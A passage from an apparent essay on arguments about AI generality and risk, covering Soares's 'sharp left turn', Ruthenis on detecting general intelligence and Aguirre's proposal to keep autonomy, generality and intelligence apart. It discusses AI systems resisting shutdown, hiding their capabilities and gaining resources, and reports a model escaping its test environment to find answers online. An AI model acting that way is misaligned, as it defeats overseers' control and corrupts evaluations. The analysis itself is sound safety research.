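The proofs of 2026 do not show whether such a system could help with alignment. Programs cannot check a plan for aligning a future AI the way they can check a proof, so a model could produce many convincing plans that would fail.

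### The sharp left turn

Generality can come in degrees and still rise suddenly. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, tells a story about OpenMind, a fictional team that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. Simple training is enough to make the systems follow instructions, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system begins to do well in fields far outside its training, and its good behaviour falls apart. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". The argument behind the story is:

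1. *Many kinds of training teach the same general methods of thinking, so a system that learns them well enough will suddenly begin to master fields it never trained in.*
2. Nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers want.
3. The good behaviour that developers trained into weaker versions will not survive the change.
4. So alignment fails just as the system becomes dangerous.

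Soares expects AI systems to learn similar methods of thinking, but their goals can still differ. Similarly, an honest bookkeeper and an embezzler both need to get their sums right, and both find out when they make a mistake. They will become equally good at arithmetic, but this won't make the embezzler honest. Soares also points out that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. He expects this reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown once the system is capable enough.

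His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these helped them pass on their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as a goal.

A commenter objected that humans are one of the most successful species by this measure, and that many nobles planned carefully to continue their bloodlines. These examples show that a badly transferred goal can give good results for a long time, but they don't show that natural selection transferred the goal. More importantly, developers can foresee the problem and change the training, which natural selection could not do. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance.

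Another commenter suggested that an AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals consistently enough to resist shutdown, even if both abilities have the same underlying structure. The commenter gave the analogy of matter and energy, which are equivalent, although learning to produce enormous amounts of energy did not enable people to produce enormous amounts of matter.

Soares's point about goals does not require general intelligence to be a single thing or to arrive suddenly, since a system that gradually became more capable could also keep the wrong goal. But gradual change would let developers see small failures before large ones and learn from them. The claim that they will get no such chance depends on the change being sudden, which Soares supports by citing how abruptly humans overtook other animals in speed, altitude and cargo. If culture explains that jump, the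 jump is much weaker evidence of what will happen during an AI's training.

Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects AI systems to give such answers before a sharp left turn. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without that turn, but he doesn't say which. Proving famous conjectures is a reasonable candidate, though he could still answer that the systems that do this have not mastered bioengineering or psychology.

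### Whether anyone would notice

Ruthenis thinks that even a gradual start might not help, because experiments on a weak general intelligence would mostly test its heuristics. Suppose general reasoning determines 2 of every 100 actions a system takes, and heuristics determine the rest. A safety method that works perfectly on the heuristics and not at all on general reasoning will seem 98 per cent reliable, and safety work on general reasoning will look like a waste of money. If general reasoning later determines 90 of every 100 actions, the same method will be 10 per cent reliable.

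Developers could try to detect general intelligence as it forms, stop the training and study the system while it is weak. Ruthenis thinks this would require frequent pauses in training and much better tools for examining networks from the inside.

A commenter asked whether a behavioural test might be enough, and argued that people show their general intelligence by doing science, so it should be possible to test AI systems for the same thing. In reply, Ruthenis considered training an AI on everything people knew up to some date and asking it to reproduce later discoveries.

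If the later period is short, the AI might pass without general intelligence. Most of the work behind each discovery would already be in its training data, and it could combine a fact from physics with one from biology even if no single human expert knew both. If the period is long, such as 1940 to 2020, combining known facts would not be enough. But most people would fail that test too, and Ruthenis thinks an AI that passed it would already be dangerous. There might be a suitable period in between, but Ruthenis did not know how to find it.

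The reader suggested removing a whole field instead. Developers could filter out everything about complexity theory, for example, then give the AI the problems that led people to invent the field and see whether it could reinvent the field. Ruthenis agreed that such tests would be useful.

This experiment would also test whether a general system can rebuild what its developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues have shown how to do the filtering, though a field of mathematics may be harder to remove than a topic in biology, because other subjects use the field's ideas without its vocabulary. A model might reinvent only a few basic concepts, and developers could measure how far each new model got. These measurements would give them some warning even if general intelligence has no threshold.

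The reader also proposed increasing an AI's resources very slowly as it approached human level. Ruthenis thought this could work in principle, but worried that a system only slightly smarter than people could hide what it was and might already be able to kill everyone. The reader doubted that such a system could clearly defeat humanity, because there might not be enough computing power to run a huge number of copies of it. Their disagreement about testing therefore depends partly on how dangerous the first system to pass the test would be.

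### Keeping three properties apart

If generality makes a capable system dangerous, governments could try to restrict it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes restricting it in combination with two other properties. Aguirre, a physicist, takes the letters AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. By these he means acting independently, handling a broad range of tasks, and being good at them. His argument is roughly this:

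1. The gravest risks come from systems that have all three properties to a high degree.
2. *Developers can build systems with one or two of the properties and keep them from acquiring the rest.*
3. Such systems can provide almost everything that people want from AI.
4. So governments should prevent the full combination and allow other kinds of AI.

*General intelligence* gives an example of why the combination matters. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it could consider only legal Go moves. A general AI with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that tired people play badly, and that a phone call at night would wake him. The goal is no more sinister, but the general AI has many more ways to pursue it.

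The chapter "Engineering the future" in *Keep the Future Human* calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". The safest have only one of three properties: autonomy (a bidding program for auctions), generality (a small language model) or intelligence (AlphaGo). Systems with two of them are more useful but need much more careful management. Aguirre would also allow people to combine limited components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, much like Drexler's services, if humans can monitor how the components work together. For systems that act by themselves, he wants a well-justified estimate of the probability of failure. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a human can always switch the system off.

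*general intelligence* warns against overextending the objection that no useful ability can be separated from dangerous generality. Its example is someone who insists that even tic-tac-toe requires an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can, so nobody could safely build a program to play it. Some people did seriously, and wrongly, predict that superhuman Go would require general AI.

Driving red cars and driving blue cars are at the other extreme, and the designs that matter most to Aguirre lie in between. *general intelligence* lists several that people have seriously defended, including an AI that only makes predictions, one that writes plans for humans to carry out, and one that is a superb engineer but knows little about human psychology. It treats each as a factual question about how close one ability is to another. Moonshot's test partly answers the question in one case,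 because even after the cuts, a strong programming model was not far from being a strong hacking model.

Autonomy is hard to keep separate from intelligence. Aguirre calculates that a system needs to be about 97 per cent reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task half the time. At 99.9 per cent, it could complete a task of about 690 steps half the time. Making a system more accurate therefore also lets it work alone for longer. Aguirre also notes that people can turn a language model into an agent by adding fairly simple software, so a limit on autonomy would have to cover what users do as well as what developers build.

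Generality is difficult to restrict by law. Given Majumdar's objection, a legal limit would have to specify the tasks and budgets it covers. Aguirre relies mainly on caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI, together with strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Computation is much easier to measure than generality, but capping it would also restrict some powerful narrow systems.

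Aguirre's argument depends less on a theory of general intelligence than the other three do. It assumes only that risk increases as a system becomes broader and more independent, and it doesn't require a threshold. His claim that developers can keep the properties apart is sound for programs like AlphaGo, but much less certain for systems that already have two of the properties. He admits that the restrictions would delay cures for diseases, but argues that people could still build AGI later, once they knew how to do it safely, whereas they might not be able to undo a mistake.

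### Arguments that need only competence and goals

Some of the best-known worries about AI do not depend on how a system thinks. Suppose a system can write software, manage money and persuade people, and has a lasting goal that its developers did not intend. It would then have a reason to gain resources and prevent people from switching it off, and the skills to try. These skills could come from general intelligence, from 10,000 heuristics, or from a collection of Drexler's services with a coordinator that pursues the goal.

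Even a temporary goal can cause trouble. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped its closed test environment in August and looked for the answers online. To explain this, we need only assume that K3 was trying to score well and was good enough with computers to find a way the testers had not intended.

An AI could also surpass people without being more general than they are. As *general intelligence* points out, it might run much faster and share information among its copies much more quickly than people can talk. Or it might be so good at programming that it could give itself new specialised skills more easily than humans can learn them.

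Other risks do not require the AI to have goals of its own. Somebody who wants a chemical weapon today has to find and pay a team of chemists, then persuade them to do something plainly wrong. Aguirre worries that a capable and obedient AI would remove these obstacles. He also expects AI to displace many workers and concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Solving alignment would not prevent any of this, since the AI would be doing what somebody asked.

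The four-part definition matters more when people have to judge a system by the tests it has taken. A company can measure how well its model hacks or deceives and use the results without any theory of general intelligence. But a model that can build new abstractions and use them straight away may also have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test.
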